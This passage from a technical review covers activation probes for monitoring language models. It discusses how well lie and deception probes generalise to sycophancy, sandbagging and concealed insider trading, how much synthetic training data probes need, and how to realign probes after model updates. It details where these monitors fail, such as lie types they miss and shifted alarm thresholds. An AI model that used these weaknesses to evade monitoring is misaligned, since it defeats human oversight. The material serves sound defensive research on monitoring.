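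Probes trained on the other collections pooled together, with no labels from the target, did about as well as probes trained on the target collection itself. The pooled probes also had four or eight times as many training examples, and the study does not separate the effects of variety and quantity. Pooling did not work for every target. When the probes used all coordinates, two collections of patients' questions stayed at about 0.44, though these two figures are imprecise because the test sets contained only 8 and 19 errors.

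The benefit also did not carry over to a different task. Probes trained on all nine medical collections averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension, and probes trained on all five reading collections averaged 0.489 on medical questions. The tasks differ in format, topic and what counts as an error, so the variety across nine medical sources did not help with a reading target.

Even a much larger pool of training datasets can leave gaps. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes for intent in Llama-3.1-8B on 28 datasets and tests them on a 29th. The best design averaged 0.918 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. On one unfamiliar dataset, all five probe designs classified fewer than 3% of the texts correctly. The study attributes this to a shift in the scale of the scores, a threshold problem that more training data had not prevented.

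### Why a tenth of the coordinates worked better

Jafar and colleagues got their best results with 250 coordinates when they ranked all 2,560 by an F statistic, which compares the variance between right and wrong answers with the variance within each group. For reading, they computed F on the pooled data, which raised the AUROC from 0.763 to 0.807. For medical questions, the best ranking favoured coordinates whose F was similar in every source, which raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.689.

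The ranking may not have found coordinates that signal errors everywhere, since ten random sets of 250 coordinates achieved 0.050 of the 0.062 gain on medical questions and 0.026 of the 0.044 gain on reading. The remaining lead in AUROC over random sets is too small to distinguish from zero in either task. The F statistic also ignores direction, and only 11% of the coordinates chosen for medical questions pointed the same way in all eight sources. A ranking that took direction into account raised this share to 58%, but its AUROC was 0.677, the same as for random coordinates.

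Most of the gain therefore comes from having fewer weights to fit. With 2,560 weights and at most a few thousand examples, a probe can fit the topics and style of particular collections. A random tenth of the coordinates can still retain much of the signal if the coordinates are strongly correlated, since a pattern that runs through all of them will also appear in that subset. Ying and colleagues found this redundancy in Llama-3.3-70B, where the variation in their data was equivalent to fewer than 100 independent dimensions out of 8,192.

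Another way of restraining the fit worked equally well. Jafar and colleagues kept all 2,560 coordinates but trained the weights in small steps and stopped when the AUROC on validation data no longer improved. This gave AUROCs of 0.691 and 0.795. They intended this as a control for a method that also penalises differences in the probe's loss between sources, which should favour signals that hold in all of them. With the penalty, the AUROCs were slightly lower, at 0.669 and 0.790.

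An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights might have been enough, without discarding coordinates. All 14 standard pooled probes ended up with the strongest penalty available, and the study did not test stronger ones. A developer should extend that range before discarding coordinates, since this takes only a few more fits. If selection still seems worthwhile, the ranking should be chosen carefully, because the best ranking on each task did worse than random selection on the other. Ranking coordinates by the average signed difference between wrong and right answers, scaled by its uncertainty, did well on both tasks, scoring 0.688 and 0.798. For comparison, adding 50 labelled target examples to a medical probe that used all coordinates brought it only to 0.641.

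### Whether one direction can detect every kind of lie

Pooling data can produce a probe that works on new kinds of text only if a single direction separates the classes in every kind. Ying and colleagues looked for such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also included the sycophantic, "dishonest person", roleplay, insider-trading and sandbagging data described earlier. Their probes were logistic regressions on the average activation at layer 33.

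Probes trained on one kind of statement transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. In most cases, the probes also transferred well to the roleplay, insider-trading and sandbagging data, but they failed almost completely on the sycophantic and "dishonest person" data. A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

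A single direction works on every dataset in the study, though most of the single-dataset probes missed it. However, the researchers used cross-validation within each dataset, so the joint probe had been trained on other sycophantic lies before it was tested on sycophantic lies. The result therefore does not show that a developer could find this direction without examples of the difficult kinds of lies.

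A joint probe can also combine several specific directions instead of finding one that all lies share. Suppose lies of one kind differ from honest answers only in coordinate 1, and lies of a second kind differ only in coordinate 2. The weights (1, 1, 0) detect both kinds, and they would look like a general lie detector in any test that used only those two. But they would miss a third kind that differs only in coordinate 3. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may combine several specific ones.

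Their erasure experiment supports a view between the two extremes. They removed everything in the activations that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked on the data they were trained on, but transferred to only some of the remaining kinds. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared signal lay in directions common to three to six kinds of data, and little lay in directions common to all or specific to one.

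The overlap also depends on how developers train the language model. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which was further trained as an assistant. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A developer who tests a probe's breadth on a base model may therefore overestimate how well it will detect lies told by the assistant built from that model.

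### Probes matched to one kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for choosing a probe to suit the expected threat. They used instruction-pair probes, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. To train one, a developer places the same factual statement after each of two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and trains the probe to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. The developer leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe is less likely to learn whether the statement is true.

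The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The prompts covered many kinds of deception and many wordings, while the facts were always short, self-contained statements and there were only three layers. The result is good evidence that a developer should work on the prompts before collecting more such facts. We can't infer much from it about the value of adding data such as real examples of sycophancy, because the experiment included nothing comparable.

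To see whether matching helps, the researchers wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets.

| Choice of probe on Gemma-2-9B | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on 150 labelled examples | 0.721 |
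| The best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on questions where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. The standard probe did worse than chance on these, with an AUROC of 0.374, while the probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best of many probes. Two further experiments give a better idea of what a developer could expect. In the first, the researchers chose a probe on half of a dataset, and it was the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but choosing a probe this way still requires target labels. In the second, which required no target labels, they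 generated new test data for each of the 16 types of deception and used the probe designed for that type. It beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three of the 16 in only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance is useful, but it does not reliably identify the best probe.

A general direction could still exist despite this evidence. Every probe in the comparison, including the one chosen for all datasets, learned from one prompt pair and simple facts. Natarajan and colleagues did not train a probe on all the prompt pairs together, so they have shown only that no single pair they tried was enough, which is narrower than the claim in their title. Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so even the matched probes left most of the available signal unused.

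A fairer test of general training is to train a probe on several pooled kinds of lie and test it on a kind left out of the pool. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Llama-3.3-70B and Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that the tested models produced themselves. The pooled probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92, but this average excludes one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In that dataset, a lie and an honest denial can use exactly the same words.

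They compared the pooled probe with a direction that needs no labelled lies. The model plays a set of deceptive characters and a set of honest ones, and the difference between the two sets' average activations becomes the weight vector. This direction matched the pooled probe on the same average and beat probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models, though it failed on Qwen. It is an easy starting point for a developer who has no labelled deception. But when lies and honest denials used the same words, these role-play directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. Asking the characters more varied questions did not help either, so variety is useful only if it changes something the probe was wrongly relying on.

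### Breaking the link between the concept and its clues

A developer can choose that variety deliberately. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. They built three test sets in which the true answer goes with the opposite of a usual clue:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
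- **Belief of a character.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false but has no instruction to say it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones.

All eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed when both true and false answers followed a prompt to play a character, such as a conspiracy theorist, although some had seemed to work when only the false answers did. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and added answers that conflicted with an instruction, so that truth no longer correlated with following instructions. This probe passed all three tests and had the best overall result.

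In the two-coordinate example, dataset B served the same purpose for length. The developer can add such examples without knowing the target, but has to guess which clues the probe might rely on. For a deception probe, obedience to the prompt is an obvious candidate, because the lies in most training sets come from prompts that ask for them.

### How many synthetic examples to generate

Developers may have no labelled conversations before deployment, so they often ask a language model to write some. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) examined how many a probe needs for each of three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training examples. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of them, mainly using activations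 from Gemma-3-27B, and tested the probes on 14 datasets, each containing a different kind of conversation.

A description of the expected traffic is useful for generating a probe's training data, even when no sample of that traffic exists. One comparison generated training sets from either a general prompt that only defined the concept or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. With 590 examples, the detailed prompt raised the average AUROC for instruction following from 0.71 to 0.84. It added 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes situations, depending on which model wrote the examples, and at most 0.03 for harmful replies.

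With detailed prompts, using 80 examples instead of 590 cost at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following it cost between 0.08 and 0.21. To compare the concepts, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its eventual gain, so m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

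Instruction following could need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because learning one kind does not help with the others. The six kinds of failure include refusing to answer a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document and repeating the answer to an earlier question. To separate the two explanations, Checkervarty trained some probes only on examples of the tested kind and others on a mixture of all six. The table gives the medians for real labelled conversations.

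| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds, K | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size, tested kind only | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Half-gain size, mixture of all kinds | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| Ratio of mixture to tested kind, R | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| AUROC from one kind to the others, T | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Examples of the right kind are almost equally efficient for all three concepts, but the efficiency of a mixture of K kinds differs greatly between them. R is close to 1 if examples of one kind help equally with the others, and close to K if they don't help at all, because then only one example in K is useful for a given kind. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for about two thirds of the gap in data needs between instruction following and the other two concepts in real conversations, and about four fifths in synthetic ones.

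A developer can use this before seeing any traffic. The first step is to list the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers and generate some labelled examples of each. The second is to train a probe on each kind and measure its average AUROC on the others, T. The ratio is then roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

a straight line that gives 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when it is no better than chance (T = 0.5). For the real conversations in the table it gives 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1, close to the measured 1.5, 2.5 and 4.7. Multiplying by about 10 examples per kind gives a half-gain size for the whole mixture, and the training set should be several times larger than that to approach the plateau.

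The rule is less accurate on synthetic conversations, the only ones available before deployment. Synthetic examples of different instruction failures resemble each other more than real ones do, with a T of 0.80 instead of 0.59. From these examples, the rule predicts a ratio of 3.0, but the measured median was 6.3. A developer who has only synthetic data should therefore plan for at least twice the predicted ratio.

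Adding more synthetic examples also cannot make up for an unrealistic generator. Probes trained on real examples of the tested kind approached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while probes trained on synthetic examples of that kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96. The synthetic results may be slightly too high, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking the probes on real labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests. A developer without such conversations would have to make that decision using synthetic ones.

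### Choosing directions before fitting the weights

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a developer with only one labelled dataset can restrict the probe to directions that are likely to matter elsewhere. They started from the top 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's roleplay activations, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. A probe trained on a subset of these components still learns its weights from roleplay labels, but it can't use directions outside the subset.

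They first used target labels to find out how well the probe could perform with a good subset of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on the target. With about 15 components, the roleplay probe's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on reports that conceal insider trading, and with about 14 it rose from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. Both results are close to those of probes trained on the target. The roleplay data therefore contain enough information to set useful weights once the misleading directions are removed.

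Finding those directions without target labels is harder. The components with the largest weights in the original roleplay probe transferred no better than the full probe. Yoo and Skapars therefore had the language model GPT-5-mini rate the components. For each one, they gave it the eight roleplay examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting unfamiliar deception. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs.

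A probe restricted to those 19 components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search with target labels. On sandbagging it reached 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. One selected component contrasted denying or deflecting with providing details, and another contrasted guarded, public-relations language with plainer wording. Both are plausible signs of deception, but honest people also deny things and choose their words carefully.

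Probes trained on the 19 components with the most variance, or on the 81 that the language model had not selected, did much worse on both targets, so the model's choice carried some information. But in the Gemma-3 study, a random control reproduced most of the gain, and Yoo and Skapars did not try random sets of 19. They also had only 231 usable roleplay responses for training, so part of their improvement may come from fitting fewer weights.

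## Repairing a probe after an update to the same model

Fine-tuning often changes the direction a probe relies on without erasing the signal. A developer can look for the new direction without labels by using realignment, which maps the updated model's activations back to the original model's before the old probe scores them.

### How realignment works

1. Collect unlabelled texts similar to those the probe will monitor.
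2. Run each text through the old and the new version, and record both activations at the probe's layer with the same pooling rule. If the probe monitors replies, both versions must process the same replies, whichever version wrote them.
3. Subtract each version's average activation. For text i, this leaves a new activation xᵢ and an old one yᵢ.
4. Fit a matrix A so that Axᵢ is as close as possible to yᵢ.

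Two ways of fitting A are common. Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large entries. It minimises

Σᵢ‖Axᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the columns of X and Y hold the xᵢ and yᵢ, the solution is

A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Alpman and Altun (2026) use it in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* to move probes between different models. They compute the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, and the best map is A = UVᵀ. Ridge regression can also undo stretching, which a rotation can't (*Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, 2026).

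Adding the averages back gives the mapped activation Ah + c, where c is the old average minus A times the new average. The old probe's score for it is

w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b),

because w·(Ah) = wᵀAh = (Aᵀw)·h. The developer can therefore install Aᵀw as the new weights and w·c + b as the new constant. The map itself never has to run in production, and the monitor costs no more than before.

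In the earlier example, the discriminant has weights (2, 0.125), harmless texts average (0, 0), harmful texts average (2, 2), and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 16. If an update rotates the activation space by 90 degrees, a text with the old activation (x, y) now has (−y, x). Harmful texts then average (−2, 2), and the first coordinate has the variance of 16. The frozen weights still rely almost entirely on that coordinate, so the AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.37.

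Two unlabelled texts are enough to repair this probe. If the update moved one from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the other from (0, 2) to (−2, 0), the only matrix that maps both back has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its transpose turns the weights (2, 0.125) into (−0.125, 2), and c is zero because the update left the origin in place. Every text now gets its old score, so the AUROC and the false-positive rate return to their old values.

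With ridge regression, the new weights have a second interpretation. Substituting the solution for A gives

Aᵀw = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X(Yᵀw),

and Yᵀw is simply the list of the old probe's scores on the unlabelled texts, measured from their average. These are the weights the developer would get by training a new probe to predict the old probe's scores. Realignment thus copies the old probe's judgements, including its mistakes.

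### Duan's repair experiment

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four monitors. The frozen probe was still good enough in 105 of them. For the other 111, Duan looked for the least demanding repair that was sufficient, considering realignment first, then score calibration, a probe trained on a few labels, and full retraining. Realignment was sufficient in all 111.

Two controls showed that the pairing of the activations mattered. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other fitted the map after shuffling the pairs, so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different text. Both made the probes perform much worse than they did with no repair.

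The criterion for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Most of the probes that fine-tuning had damaged in Duan's main benchmark were still above 0.70, so on a literal reading they met the second condition before any repair. The test also couldn't show whether the scores needed calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling doesn't change that order.

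The AUROCs are more convincing than the count of repaired cells. The personal-data probes needed repair most often, in 51 of their 54 cells. Their AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored it to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. For harmful prompts, where 27 cells needed repair, AUROC reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. The remaining repairs were 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. Duan reports these results for the best of the label-free maps, so they may be slightly optimistic, but recovery was nearly complete, well past the halfway mark.

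### How many unlabelled texts the map needs

Duan fitted the map on texts separate from the test texts, but doesn't report how many fitting texts there were or what fitting method was used. A developer therefore can't learn from this experiment how many texts to collect. Other studies used several hundred to several thousand.

If activations have 4,000 coordinates, an unrestricted map has 16 million entries. Each text provides 4,000 equations, so it takes about 4,000 sufficiently varied texts for the data alone to determine the map. With fewer texts, the result depends on the method's assumptions. Alpman and Altun fitted rotations on 600 sentences and note that such a map has a rank of at most 599, so it discards any part of an activation outside the directions those sentences span.

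A few hundred or a thousand texts can still be enough to restore a ranking if activations vary mostly along a few directions, as they did in the data of Ying and colleagues. The choice of texts then matters as much as their number. Cooking questions alone provide little information for fitting a map along directions in which activations vary only among requests for weapons, and the probe may depend on those directions.

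A developer can check the map without labels by holding back some of the texts. For each one, the realigned score should match the old probe's score on the old model. A high correlation suggests that the map preserves the ranking. The two sets of scores should also have the same average and spread, and the same share of each should lie above the threshold.

### A restored ranking with the wrong false-positive rate

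That last comparison is necessary because a map can preserve the ranking and still change how often the probe raises an alarm. Suppose the update in the example also doubles the noisy coordinate, so that (x, y) becomes (−2y, x). The Procrustes method, fitted on harmless texts, finds the same rotation but can't undo the doubling. The AUROC falls only from 0.93 to 0.92, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 1.6%.

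Shire and Kim measured this on real updates. They fitted maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, kept the probe and its threshold fixed, and counted how often the false-positive rate differed from its 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Nine cases in each group | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly base models turned into chat models | 9 | 6 |
| New releases and post-training steps, mostly of chat models | 9 | 4 |
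| LoRA fine-tunes of one Mistral model | 9 | 3 |

None of these realigned probes met Duan's criteria for damage, but neither did the frozen probes, so realignment had no ranking to repair. The test therefore doesn't contradict Duan's results. It shows what happens when a developer realigns a probe whose direction is still good. In the second group, the update had changed the false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in only three of the nine cases, so the ridge map spoiled several thresholds that would have been fine without it.

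One possible reason is that regression shrinks its predictions. If a least-squares map explains 80% of the variance in the old scores, the predicted scores have only 89% of the original spread. With normally distributed scores, a threshold set for 1% false positives then flags only 0.5% of harmless texts. The ridge penalty shrinks the scores further, and its effect is strong with 1,000 texts and several thousand coordinates. After a small update, when the right map is close to the identity, penalising A's distance from the identity would make more sense than penalising its distance from zero.

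Shire and Kim's evidence for this explanation is mixed. They incorrectly predicted how much each kind of map would shrink the scores. Whether rotations came closer to the target than ridge maps depended on how strongly they had regularised the probe. They also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the table isn't a strong reason to prefer rotations.

The texts used to fit the map may also have mattered. When Shire and Kim fitted a ridge map on the probe's training prompts plus 1,000 other harmful prompts, it did no worse than the frozen probe in any of the seven model pairs they tested from the first group. They had expected it to do worse in at least four. A map fitted only on harmless prompts has no examples of how the activations for harmful prompts moved, so a mix of both is safer. Whichever map developers use, they need to measure the false-positive rate again afterwards, and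 they can correct it by resetting the threshold.

Realignment was hard to sabotage, at least through the fitting texts. Shire and Kim replaced up to 1% of these texts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. The realigned false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, all with ridge maps.

### Rescaling each coordinate instead

A simpler repair needs no pairs of activations. Many probes first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After an update, the developer can recompute these averages and standard deviations on the new activations and keep the rest of the probe unchanged. This can shift and stretch each coordinate but can't mix them, so it would not have repaired the 90-degree rotation.

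Recomputing the statistics works only if the new texts contain the same share of harmful examples as the old ones. When Shire and Kim recomputed them on the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target across the first group. When they used simulated traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other.

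The two-coordinate example shows why. In a balanced set, the average lies halfway between the two classes, but in ordinary traffic it lies almost at the harmless average. Subtracting the traffic average instead of the balanced one raises every score by nearly half the distance between the classes. That shift alone increases the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9%. A developer who has a balanced set of labelled texts can avoid the problem, but could also use those texts to retrain the probe.

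### Drift during continued training

Probes are harder to repair when the model is still in training, because its activations keep changing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied this in small language models. Probes matched to an earlier checkpoint fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, since an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations fully restored the probes in all nine cases.

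Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it, while maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. The drift was therefore more than a rotation, but it involved a limited number of directions. The evidence is thin because the comparison covered only three pairs of models, and only one pair was an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. The models in the other two pairs were trained from different random starting points.

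Further training can also remove the signal, and no map can then recover it. In another experiment, Dingeto trained the 160-million-parameter model Pythia with additional classifiers that forced one layer to record which common words had appeared recently. New probes detected those words with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the classifiers, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps their AUROCs were close to those for a model that had never had the classifiers.

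A larger model seems to show both effects at once. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a version of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Each prompt listed pairs of names and tasks, and a probe had to identify the task paired with one of the names. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With probes retrained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The rest may be lost signal, but the retrained probes showed no clear trend in another test with ten pairs per prompt.

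### Moving a probe through the stages of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning often comes next. OLMo 3 is useful for studying this process because its developers released checkpoints after each stage (*Represented but misread*, 2026).

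Most of the change in a probe's direction happens in the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probe directions from the supervised, preference-tuned and final reasoning versions of OLMo 3 had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, in both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with them of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

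*Fighting the drift*, a concurrent study summarised by Shire and Kim, tested frozen probes across the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. It also found that most of the loss in probe performance appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Label-free alignment recovered much of that loss, but the realigned probe sometimes levelled off below a retrained probe and sometimes did worse than the frozen one. A developer who has labelled texts should therefore compare the realigned probe with the frozen one before switching to it.

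But a frozen probe may still work after the safety direction changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied safety probes from four base models, unchanged, to their successors, including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the probes' AUROCs were good enough for reuse, and the angle between the old and new safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

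For example, suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 within a class, and the mean difference between harmful and harmless texts is (2, 0) before the update. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92. The update raises the second coordinate by 2 for harmful texts and leaves the first unchanged. The mean difference turns by 45 degrees to (2, 2), but the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.92.

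Realignment doesn't help here because the first coordinate already reproduces the old score perfectly. A retrained probe would use both coordinates and reach 0.98. Real post-training can add signal in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that post-training lowered the error of truth probes on OLMo-3 at every number of training labels. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy of their name-and-task probe on OLMo-2 7B rose from 0.787 for the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning.

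### Choosing between realignment and retraining

If the developer still has the original labelled texts and the labels describe the texts themselves, retraining is usually better, because a retrained probe can use any signal the update added. Alpman and Altun, whose method is designed to avoid retraining, also recommend it in this case.

Realignment is for cases where those texts are unavailable. The developer may have deleted them, privacy rules may forbid moving them, or an outside supplier may have built the probe without sharing its data. Realignment also helps when many probes use the same layer, since one map updates them all and can keep them running while someone collects data for retraining.

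If the labels depend on the model's behaviour, realignment can preserve judgements that are no longer correct after the update. For example, a probe that detects questions the old model can't answer may keep flagging chemistry questions after the updated model has learned to answer them. Finding out what the updated model gets wrong requires new labels.

If the frozen probe still ranks texts well, it is better to leave its weights alone and check only the threshold. Realignment also requires the old model, or at least its activations on a fixed set of texts. A developer who expects an update should therefore save the activations of several thousand varied texts, including harmful ones, before retiring the old version.

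## Moving a probe to a different model

Separately trained models start from different random weights, so a developer can't copy a probe's weights from one to another, even if their activation vectors are the same length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activation vectors. Probes copied from one model to the other had an average AUROC of 0.480 on multiple-choice tasks and 0.497 on detecting unsafe replies. Individual multiple-choice results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so a single test could suggest that a copied probe works, or that it only needs its sign flipped.

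A developer without target labels can work around this problem by translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, by describing each text in a way that doesn't depend on coordinates, or by building a space that several models share.

### A linear map fitted on ordinary text

Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to translate activations between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps by ridge regression, as a developer would after an update, but used sentences from Wikipedia. They then moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models.

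The map has to run from the new model to the old one, because the old probe can only score activations in the old model's coordinates. Moving a steering vector, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour (for instance, to make it more truthful), requires a map from the old model to the new one. If M is that map's matrix, a displacement δ in the old model becomes Mδ in the new one. The map's constant drops out because it shifts both ends of the displacement equally. When the models have different widths, neither map is the inverse of the other, so a developer who needs both has to fit both.

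The earlier two-coordinate discriminant, with weights (2, 0.125), shows the effect of mixing up the two maps. Suppose the new model stretches the noisy second coordinate tenfold, so that (x, y) becomes (x, 10y). The map from new to old divides that coordinate by ten, so the weights become (2, 0.0125), every score stays the same, and the AUROC remains 0.93. Applying the map from old to new to the weights instead gives (2, 1.25), which gives the noisy coordinate a hundred times too much weight and lowers the AUROC to 0.66. Steering along the mean difference (2, 2) does require the map from old to new, which gives (2, 20).

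Sadeghi and Becker tried both maps on their probes. The table shows how much of the above-chance AUROC (the AUROC minus 0.5) each moved probe kept, compared with a probe trained on the new model.

| Probe moved | Truthfulness, correct map | Truthfulness, wrong map | Sentiment, correct map | Sentiment, wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 62% | 89% | 84% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 10% | 86% | −10% |
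| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 74% | 91% | 86% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 10% | 91% | 17% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 83% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 87% | 91% | 85% |

With the correct map, moved probes had AUROCs of about 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for probes trained on the new model. The wrong map ruined every probe moved into Gemma but only slightly damaged those moved between several other pairs of models, so a developer could easily overlook the mistake.

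The percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The moved probes kept only 65 to 79% of the separation between classes, measured as the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. A probe trained on the new model with an AUROC of 0.97 and normally distributed scores would catch 63% of positive texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A moved probe that kept 70% of that separation would have an AUROC of 0.91 but catch only 32% at the same false-positive rate.

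The probes worked this well even though the maps were poor, explaining 48 to 70% of the variance in new Wikipedia sentences and only 13 to 47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts. These figures average over thousands of coordinates, whereas a probe needs only one weighted sum of those coordinates to be accurate.

A map can't improve a bad probe. The plain mean difference separated the classes poorly in Gemma (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) and did worse after the move to Llama and Qwen (0.52 to 0.58). The results in the table come from regularised discriminants, which do well in all three models. Sadeghi and Becker chose the regularisation strength using target labels, an advantage that a real deployment lacks. This advantage is probably small, because the best strength relative to the within-class variance was similar in every case.

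Maps restricted to rotations and reflections, for which the two directions of mapping give the same weights, worked about as well as the ridge maps in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, which moved sentiment probes into Gemma, they kept only 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the ridge maps. Ridge regression is therefore the safer choice for moving probes between unrelated models, at least for ranking. All of this evidence comes from three models, and a peculiarity of one of them affects eight of the twelve cases.

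### Describing texts by their angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. Any other text can then be described by the angle between its activation u and the activation v of each anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor in a fixed order, whatever the width of the model. The developer trains a linear probe on these lists in the old model. To use the probe in the new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, computes each text's angles to them and applies the probe unchanged.

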